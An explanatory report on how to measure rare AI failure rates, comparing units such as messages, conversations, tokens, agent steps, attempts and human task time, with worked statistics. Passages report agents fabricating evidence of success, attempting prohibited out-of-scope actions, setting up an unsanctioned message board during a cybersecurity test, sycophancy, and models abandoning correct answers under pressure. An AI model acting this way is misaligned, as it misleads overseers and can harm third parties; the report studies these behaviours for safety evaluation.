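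These distances seemed out of reach for test fleets. The four companies in the California data drove only 4.3 million miles in two years. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles now almost equal the shorter distance but are only 3% of the longer one. The shorter distance is enough only if nobody dies. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant comparison.

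Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's record through 2024, but this was weak evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, about one fatal crash would be expected in Waymo's 50 million miles, and there would be none about a third of the time. About six would be expected in 271.3 million miles.

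Less severe crashes are more common, so measuring their rate takes much less driving. Waymo's cars had three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far beyond what chance would explain. Showing this took hundreds of millions of miles rather than billions.

The total also pools every version of the software Waymo has used. Waymo defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research and evaluates each new release separately before using it. If each release had to be driven 275 million miles without a death, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need 69 weeks per release.

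## Failures per message, per conversation and per user

A chatbot can fail only when someone writes to it, so its exposure is a count of demands, unlike a car's, which grows with every mile. A demand could be one message, one conversation or everything one user sends in a week.

A tester also chooses a unit when drawing the sample. Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from ChatGPT's logs and graded only the reply to each one. A conversation with 40 user messages was therefore 40 times as likely to enter their sample as a conversation with one. Drawing conversations at random would weight both equally and could give a different failure rate for the same logs.

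### From messages to conversations and users

If each message has a probability p of failure and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If messages fail independently at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% in a conversation of 10 messages and about 1% in a week for a user who sends 100 messages. When the number of messages multiplied by the failure rate is small, the chance of at least one failure is close to that product.

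Failures are rarely independent, because some users and topics are much riskier than others. In each row of this table, the average rate is 1 failure per 10,000 messages.

| Who carries the risk | Conversations of 10 messages with a failure | Users with a failure in 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Every user, at 1 in 10,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 1% of users, at 1 in 100 | 0.096% | 0.63% |
| 0.02% of users, at 1 in 2 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

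Mild clustering hardly matters in short conversations, because a failure rate of 1 in 100 messages rarely produces two failures in ten messages. Extreme clustering matters a great deal. In the last row, a fiftieth as many users see a failure in a week as in the first row, but each of them sees about 50. The share of n-message conversations with a failure lies between the per-message failure rate p, when every message in a bad conversation fails, and np, when no conversation has more than one failure.

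The risk can also change as a conversation goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in longer ones. A rate per message measured in short test conversations would then be too low for long conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that newer models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

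A higher failure rate per conversation can come from a higher risk per message or from longer conversations, and it is hard to tell which. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against Claude and 9% of those where the user did not. Anthropic attributes the difference to pressure from the user. But conversations with pushback are probably longer, and doubling the length at a constant risk per message would raise 9% to about 17%. Comparing the rates per message in the two groups would help to separate these explanations.

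### Published rates in more than one unit

OpenAI's 2025 announcement estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress, and gives each estimate in two units.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

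These are not failure rates. They describe what users wrote, and a failure would be a bad reply to one of these messages.

If the signs appeared independently from message to message, the ratio would be close to the number of messages a user sends in a week. Suppose that number averages 20, which for 800 million weekly users means about 2.3 billion messages a day. The three user rates would then be 0.2%, 1% and 0.6%, but the actual rates are between a third and a seventh of those. The signs cluster in relatively few people, who would each send about three to seven such messages a week.

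The differences between the three ratios are less informative. The psychosis figure of 0.01% is so rounded that its ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 15. For suicide, the message rate includes implicit signs while the user rate counts only explicit ones, so part of the gap comes from the different definitions.

Random false alarms raise the user rate more than the message rate, because they fall on many different people. OpenAI notes that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 message in 100,000 at random, the message rate for psychosis would rise by a tenth and the user rate by more than a quarter.

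Multiplying the user rate by the number of users gives the number of people affected. The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that at 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. But the rate covers only one week. The monthly rate would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and about 0.28% if they were different people each week.

#### Rates per conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found the potential for severe distortion of beliefs, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300. Anthropic gives the rates for value judgments and actions as 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000.

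This 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis only by coincidence. It is a share of conversations and concerns what Claude's replies might do, while OpenAI's figure is a share of weekly users and concerns what they wrote.

Sharma and colleagues chose the conversation as their unit because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. The conversation suits the problem better than the message does, because some of the patterns they found ran through 50 or more exchanges, and in those cases no single reply was the failure. In another study, OpenAI describes users whose warning signs were spread across many messages.

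But a conversation is too short a unit to capture harm that develops later. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. They treat this as a lower limit, since a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Their rates also can't be converted into numbers of people. They estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs, but those could involve 76,000 people or far fewer who return repeatedly.

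Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss such patterns, and it suggests studying them at the level of the user. Even then, a user's message count may be a poor measure of their exposure. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 users, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

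### Failure on demand or failures per hour

A message from a suicidal user is a demand on the chatbot's safeguards. Engineers have long had to choose a unit for measuring failures of protective equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 offers two measures. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the valve stays shut when it should open. The rate of dangerous failures per hour is how often the valve breaks in a way that leaves the tank unprotected.

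*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) explains that under IEC 61511, the related standard for process industries, engineers use failure on demand for equipment with at most one demand a year and failures per hour for equipment that works continuously. For equipment with more than one demand a year, they may use either measure, and the standard gives no guidance on how to choose.

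Each measure has four safety levels. A level 2 system must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands under one measure, or less than once in a million hours under the other. The limits differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so they agree at about one demand a year.

With more frequent demands, the choice matters. If the valve is the only protection, then

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

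In an example from Lundteigen and colleagues, a valve has a mechanical backup that fails 1 time in 100, and the plant's target is at most one accident in 10,000 years. With two demands a year, the valve may fail on at most 1 in 200 demands, which is level 2. With 20 demands a year, the limit is 1 in 2,000, which is level 3. In failures per hour, the same target gives a limit of about one failure per 900,000 hours for any number of demands, and that is only level 1.

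The two measures disagree because the valve can break silently and stay broken. Suppose it breaks once in ten years on average and engineers test it every year. A fault then lasts about six months before a test finds it, so the valve is broken about 5% of the time, which is its probability of failure on demand. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the same formula, the failure rate times half the test interval.

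With one demand every ten years, the formula predicts one accident in 200 years. With a demand every day, it predicts 18 accidents a year, even though the valve breaks only once a decade. The first unanswered demand would reveal the fault, so the true figure is about one accident in ten years. Whether the formula works depends on whether demands arrive more or less often than tests. The edition of IEC 61508 that HSE cites accounted for this by requiring that low-demand equipment face at most two demands per test and at most one a year. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the standard's division by demand rate "somewhat arbitrary".

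A busy chatbot receives far more than one demand a year, but failures per hour would be a poor measure for it. A model with fixed weights does not break between messages and stay broken, so the probability of failure per message is more useful. A separate filter that blocks dangerous requests is more like the valve, because if a faulty update disables it, every dangerous request gets through until someone notices. Testing a working filter on a million messages would not show how often such outages happen or how long they last.

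### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A failure rate per query averages over queries that may differ enormously in risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, uses these differences to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

The method first estimates each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measured even when it is so small that the model refuses every time the tester asks. The method then converts each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores. It assumes that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line beyond these ten scores gives the elicitation probability that only one query in a million, for example, will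 exceed. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries produces the first two rows of this table, and the line gives the other two.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance of failure per answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
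| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each tenfold fall in the share divides the logarithm of the chance by the same factor, here 1.5. The probability of at least one failure in n queries is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which is the conversation formula with a separate probability for each query. For 100,000 queries in this example, it comes to about 10%. The ten riskiest queries account for over half of the expected failures, and the riskiest 100 for about nine-tenths.

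This affects how reliable a query count is as a measure of exposure. If users draw queries at random from a fixed mix, the expected number of failures is still proportional to the number of queries. But most of the risk comes from queries that a test of 1,000 will usually miss. Adding up the failure probabilities in a typical test of that size and multiplying by 100 would underestimate the expected failures in 100,000 queries by a factor of about six. The rule of three would still give a valid upper limit, but that limit would be 3 failures per 1,000 queries when the true rate is about 1 per million.

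#### Accuracy

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This was 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

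The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller check, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a key word. Their predictions of whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They did not test deployments where the mix of queries differed from the test, or deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the test.

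#### Later tests and extensions

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They identify two causes. The tail of the scores may curve instead of following a straight line, and the test may lack a rare kind of query that deployment contains. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts would miss them 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would include at least one 94% of the time. Extrapolation cannot recover what the test left out if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrained the models to make their riskiest scores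 easier to forecast, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the chance of any harmful answer rather than of one fixed sentence. They sampled answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then reweighted them to match the original, as in importance sampling. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them at least once. Qwen2.5-7B had the same rate on one attempt but reached only 64% after 10,000.

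A query is also an imprecise unit, because the chance of failure can depend heavily on how a request is worded. When another model reworded one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Angell and colleagues forecast the riskiest queries well from a random 30% of their reworded requests. But this was easier than forecasting for a real deployment, because rewordings of the same request could appear in both the sample and the forecast set, and the forecast covered only about twice as many queries as the sample.

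A forecast also applies only to the mix of queries it was based on. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts. The probabilities varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as deployment rates.

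Replaying real conversations avoids artificial prompts but needs very large samples to find rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%, even if the simulation matched real use perfectly. They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and reweighting the results, which requires some idea of which conversations those are.

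## Tokens, steps and attempts within an agent's run

A chatbot's answer is a single demand, but an AI agent may write code, run it, read the error message and try again hundreds of times before it finishes one task. A tester can still treat the whole run as one demand and record a pass or a fail, but a single result does not show how risk builds up during the run. To predict what will happen when a customer gives the agent ten times as long, the tester has to count exposure within the run, in tokens, steps or attempts.

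Papers define a step differently. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts one step each time an agent reasons once and acts once. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts the reasoning, the action and its result as three steps, which gives the same run about three times as many steps and about a third of the failure rate per step.

### Hazard per step and runs cut off by the budget

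If hₜ is the hazard at step t, the chance of getting through n steps without a failure is

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, estimates these hazards from runs of different lengths. Many runs stop without a failure because they use up their budget, the tester's limit on tokens, steps or money. Statisticians call these runs censored. Nobody knows whether the agent would have failed at the next step, so the tester counts a censored run as exposure up to the cut-off and leaves it out afterwards.

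Suppose an agent manages a server, and a failure means deleting a file it should have kept. Testers run it 50 times with a budget of 10 steps and 50 times with a budget of 20. In each group, 10 runs fail within the first 10 steps. The other 40 short runs reach their limit without failing. Of the 40 long runs still going, 10 fail between steps 11 and 20.

The 30 failures in 100 runs give a failure rate of 30%, which underestimates the chance of failing within 20 steps because half the runs were limited to 10 steps. Leaving out the 40 short runs that hit their limit gives 30 failures in 60 runs, or 50%, which is too high because those 40 runs all survived ten steps. The Kaplan-Meier method uses each run for as long as it lasted. Of the 100 runs, 80 survived the first ten steps, and 30 of the 40 that continued survived the next ten, so the chance of surviving all 20 is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and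 the chance of failing is 40%. Analysts normally repeat the calculation at every step and plot the result as a Kaplan-Meier curve, which drops at each failure.

The method assumes that the point at which a run is cut off is unrelated to its risk of failure. A budget fixed in advance meets this condition. If an operator stops runs that look suspicious, the riskiest runs leave the count before they can fail, and the curve understates the risk.

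### The fixed chance of error per token

A well-known argument about language models amounts to a claim that tokens are the ideal unit of exposure. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If every token has the same independent probability e of an error that the model can never undo, the chance that n tokens are all correct is

(1 − e)^n.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) credits the best-known version of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If the chance of error per token, e, were 1%, half of all outputs would have gone wrong after about 70 tokens. At 0.1%, it would take about 700. By this argument, long outputs would almost never be correct.

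Agents now complete tasks much longer than this. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents 26 programming tasks of 5 to 15 rounds, with each round adding to or changing the requirements for the code the agent had already written. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 734,000 tokens per full task and completed 35% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts. Under the formula, that success rate requires e to be at most about 1 in 300,000.

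A success rate at one length cannot refute the formula, because a defender can always choose a smaller e. Miranda lists its assumptions, which are easier to test: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

#### Where errors happen

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the tokens at which answers to mathematics problems went wrong. Seven small open models each wrote one answer to each of 230 problems. After each token, the researchers restarted the model from that point 64 times and measured the share of restarts that reached the right answer. They called a token a cliff if this share fell by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for chance.

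Only 358 of the 1,610 answers contained a cliff, but a single cliff could have a large effect. On one set of problems, restarting Llama-3.1-8B just before the first cliff in its wrong answers gave a correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 23% when restarting just after it. Not all the cliffs were random slips, since 48% of those in Qwen3-8B were tokens that the model was almost certain to write at that point.

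Some failures had no cliff because the model never had a high chance of success. This was true of more than half of the problems the smallest Llama model got wrong. In those cases the risk comes from the problem itself, and the length of the answer would probably make little difference.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for errors that bunch in this way. It assumes that k key tokens carry a substantial risk of error and the rest carry almost none. With 20 key tokens at a 1% risk each, the chance of success would be about 82% whether the text had 2,000 tokens or 20,000. The formula is a hypothesis, because the paper assembled it from other people's results and did not fit it to data. If it is right, the best unit of exposure would be the number of key tokens, which an ordinary log does not record.

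Agents also tend to go wrong early. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 runs by 21 combinations of model and agent software on 89 command-line tasks. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the error that led to the failure. Half of these errors had happened by step 7, although the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The most common cause was an unchecked assumption about the task or the computer.

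Early errors are compatible with a constant hazard per step, because the first steps have the most runs left to fail. The decisive errors came at step 11.9 on average, with a median of 7, and a constant hazard with the same average would have a median of about 8. This crude check mixes easy and hard tasks, but it gives no reason to reject steps as a unit.

#### Recovery from errors

The assumption that errors are permanent fits the evidence worst. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. In Ko and colleagues' data, about a third of the answers with a cliff token were still correct. In one of these answers, the chance of success fell to 16% and then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

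Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. At each token, an on-track run has a chance e of going off track, and an off-track run has a chance r of getting back on. The long-run chance of being on track is r/(e + r). If e is 0.1% and r is 1%, this chance is 91% however long the output. The original formula gives 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 1% after 5,000. Miranda proposes fitting both models to success rates at different lengths but reports no results yet.

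These findings do not show that length is harmless. Zhao and colleagues found that after a decisive error, the agent typically had only one more step in which it could recover. On EvoCode-Bench, the average pass rate in round 5 was less than half its first-round level.

### Hazards measured turn by turn

Two studies have estimated how the hazard changes during an interaction, one with chatbots under pressure and the other with agents waiting for a reward.

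Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, tested how long nine models would stick to a correct answer. They started with 700 questions in 39 subjects and kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was right. They then sent up to eight messages pushing the model to change its mind, for instance by claiming that an expert disagreed. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure and treated a conversation that was still correct after eight messages as censored. The data cover 36,951 turns.

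In a test set of 140 conversations, 88 ended in a wrong answer. A constant hazard of about 12% per turn would produce that many failures, but the average failure would then come at turn 3.9. The actual average was turn 5.7, so the hazard must have risen as the conversations went on. Multiplying a failure rate from the first two turns by four would therefore underestimate the failures in eight turns.

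Li and colleagues also found that a sudden change of topic or wording between two messages sharply raised the hazard, in one analysis by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Their results on gradual change conflict. They describe the total change accumulated over a conversation as protective, but they also report that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change lasted a median of only 4.2 turns, against 7.8 or more for the low-risk group. One of their models summarises each conversation as a whole, and longer conversations have more time to accumulate change, so the apparent protection may be partly a result of conversations lasting longer.

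*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one sweet now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. The study collected 84,540 runs from eight older models. It counted an early claim as a failure and treated runs with no claim as censored at step 20.

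Averaged over the experimental conditions, 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step and 17.6% claimed at some point. The hazard was 6.2% at the first step and averaged about 0.7% at each later step. A tester who ran the agents for one step and assumed a constant hazard would have predicted that 72% would claim within 20 steps, about four times the true figure.

The shape of the hazard also differed between models, so no single correction for step number would suit them all. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, had an early peak for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaked both early and late for Llama-3.1-8B. Instructions also mattered. The odds of claiming at a given step were 8.7 times as high for an agent told to act as a child as for one told to act as an adult. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and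 Lung, 2026), a companion study of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, found a stronger early peak, with 12.5% of agents claiming in the first minute and 24.1% overall.

The marshmallow task is far simpler than real work, and Bogdanov and colleagues say it is not a proxy for deployment. It is useful here because the event is unambiguous and every run has the same limit, which makes the hazard easy to estimate.

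### Completion, safe stopping and out-of-scope actions

An agent can also finish its task, or notice that it cannot finish and stop. Both outcomes end its exposure to failure. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models these outcomes as competing with failure. In this model, failure is an out-of-scope action, which has an effect outside what the agent's operator approved, such as breaking into another company's computer.

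At each attempt, the agent completes the task, stops safely, takes an out-of-scope action or continues. The first three outcomes end the run. The exposure is the budget, counted in attempts, and a run that is still going when the budget is used up is censored.

Let c, s and x be the hazards of completion, safe stopping and an out-of-scope action at each attempt, and let h be their sum. If the hazards are constant, the chance of an out-of-scope action within K attempts is

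F(K) = (x/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K).

The table gives this chance for two agents that never stop safely. For each agent, the hazard of an out-of-scope action equals the hazard of completion.

| Budget (attempts) | Both hazards 0.01 | Both hazards 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.446 |
| 50 | 0.318 | 0.500 |
| 200 | 0.491 | 0.500 |
| Unlimited | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Bouke gives the figures for 10 attempts and reports the smaller as 0.092. At that budget, one agent looks nearly five times as dangerous as the other. With an unlimited budget, half of each agent's runs would end out of scope. A tester cannot apply a rate measured at one budget to another without also knowing how quickly runs end.

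Safe stopping can matter more than the budget. To keep the chance of an out-of-scope action below 5%, the operator of the slower agent could allow it only 5 attempts. If the agent had an 18% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, the total hazard would be 0.20 per attempt, and the chance of an out-of-scope action would not exceed 0.01/0.20, or 5%, whatever the budget.

Bouke also splits the out-of-scope hazard into the chance that the agent tries an out-of-scope action and the chance that its environment lets the action succeed. In one study he cites, agents tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, they tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A tester who counted only successes would conclude that the agents in the second study were much safer, although they tried more often.

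The hazard also depends on whether the task can be done. In 2026, OpenAI's agents set up an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and they made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. If attempts at impossible tasks are much riskier than attempts at possible ones, the mix formula applies to attempts as well as queries.

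#### What published evaluations record

Bouke tested whether anyone could estimate these hazards from published evidence by auditing 102 agent safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. None published all the fields needed.

| What the evaluations recorded | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effects or broken specifications | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
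| Both of these | 20 |
| Step-by-step logs released, in full or in part | 26 |
| No separation of an exhausted budget from a failure | 79 |
| No statement of whether the agent knew its budget | 90 |

Recording exhausted budgets and failures as the same outcome makes a slow agent look dangerous and makes it impossible to draw a Kaplan-Meier curve. An agent that knows its budget may take more risks as the limit approaches, so a hazard measured with one known limit may not hold under another.

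The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. The units were hard to identify. When a second reader checked 30 evaluations without seeing the first reader's answers, the two agreed on the unit only half the time. Bouke later revised many of the answers against the original papers. He designed the questions around his own model and his search was not exhaustive, so the counts describe only his sample. His main finding, that no evaluation met all the conditions, held even when he resolved every doubtful answer in the evaluations' favour.

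### How a failure changes the exposure

The external-usage assumption often fails for agents, which may keep running after they have gone wrong. Suppose agents C and D each try 100 tasks and go wrong on 10 of them, always after 10,000 tokens. A successful run takes 20,000 tokens, and each tool call accounts for 1,000 tokens. Agent C stops as soon as it goes wrong. Agent D keeps trying to repair its work until it has used its budget of 200,000 tokens.

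| Unit | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 runs | 10 | 10 |
| Failures per million tokens | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Failures per 1,000 tool calls | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Failures per million tokens up to the error | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Agent D looks twice as safe per token because it wastes more tokens. Counting tool calls instead has the same problem, because a looping agent also repeats its calls. Counting tokens only up to the error, as in survival analysis, removes the distortion.

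Real agents behave more like D. Only 18% of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' data ended soon after recovery became impossible. In another 24%, the agent kept repairing the wrong problem for a median of 21 more steps. The average failed run lasted 42 steps, with the decisive error at about step 12, so more than half of the roughly 63,000 steps in the dataset came after a decisive error. The 1,184 failures work out to 1.9 per 100 steps if we count every step, and about 4.3 if we leave out the steps after each decisive error.

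Leaving those steps out would be a mistake for some other kinds of failure. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence that it had succeeded, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable. The late steps are therefore the most important part of the exposure for a tester counting false claims of success.

#### Tokens

Tokens also have problems as a unit of exposure. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that the SWE-Effi study found failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones. The study also found that input tokens build up rapidly, because many agents send their whole history back to the model with every call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a run of 20 steps reads 210,000 tokens and a run of 40 steps reads 820,000. Doubling the steps nearly quadruples the tokens read, so the failure rate per input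 token falls as runs get longer, even if the hazard per step is constant.

The number of output tokens depends on how much a model writes at each step. Shen and colleagues' results for two versions of Claude Opus show how much this can distort a comparison. The last two rows of the table divide the share of tasks each model never completed by its average number of turns or output tokens in a full task.

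| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed in four attempts | 65.4% | 57.7% | Opus 4.7 |
| Per 1,000 turns | 0.87 | 0.98 | Opus 4.6 |
| Per million output tokens | 0.89 | 11.5 | Opus 4.6 |

Opus 4.7 completed more tasks but wrote about a fifteenth as many tokens, so its failure rate per token is 13 times as high. A buyer who chose by failures per token would reject the model that completed more tasks.

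Failed runs can be longer or shorter than successful ones, depending on which runs are compared. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But across different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and fail them more often, while agents that check their work also take more steps but fail less often. Length therefore depends on the task's difficulty and the agent's habits as well as on whether the run fails, and a tester cannot correct for all three with a single factor.

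#### Tool calls and attempts

Counting tool calls instead of tokens keeps a model's long explanations between calls from adding exposure. But one call may list the files in a folder while another runs an hour of tests, and an agent can put several commands into one call. An agent that repeats calls in a loop also inflates the count.

Attempts are a better unit if the tester fixes what counts as one and how many the agent gets. If the agent decides when to retry, failures lead to more attempts, and the exposure again depends on the failure. Attempts at the same task are also far from independent. Given a correct starting point, Opus 4.6 passed 79% of single rounds on EvoCode-Bench. If that chance applied independently to every round and every attempt, the best of four attempts at a nine-round task would get through about 74% of the rounds on average. Its actual score was 44%. The model probably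 fails some rounds every time, and its own earlier code may make later rounds harder.

Of these units, the tester fully controls only the number of whole runs, so a failure cannot change that count. But counting runs treats a five-minute run the same as a five-hour one. The tester can allow for this by weighting each run by the time a skilled person would need for the task, since that weight can be set before the agent starts.

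No published study appears to have fitted failures against tokens, steps and turns on the same logs, as Wood did for processor hours, test cases and calendar weeks at Tandem. Zhao and colleagues have released their annotated runs, with the decisive error marked in each failed run. A researcher could count the tokens, steps and tool calls up to each error and check which count gives the most even failure rate across the 21 systems. A harder test would be to estimate the hazards from runs with a small budget and use them to predict the failures in runs with a larger one.

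## Human working time as the measure of task length

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, so the agent's behaviour cannot change the measurement.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

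According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR asks them to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that people typically make about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite they studied, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

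METR then runs the agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a logistic curve to the results. Let t be the human time for a task and p the agent's chance of completing it. The curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β ln(h / t),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Suppose that an agent has a horizon of one hour and that β is 0.8. Each doubling of t then divides the odds of success by about 1.7, so the agent would complete 36% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks.

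The time a person needs for a task is the same whichever agent attempts it, so models from different years can be compared on one scale. METR does not report the agent's own working time because that time varies greatly with the company serving the model and with the agent's setup. Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR describes human time as a measure of a task's difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Hours also don't add up across separate jobs, because METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If those problems resembled METR's tasks, an agent with a one-hour horizon would fail about 500 of them.

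### The latest horizons

GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

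On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

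Human times have been measured less well as the tasks have grown longer. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and Faisal notes that most of the times in the November suite are estimates. Measured times are also biased, because averaging only the successful attempts leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

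METR thinks its human times are probably too long because the people it hires come to each task without background knowledge. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

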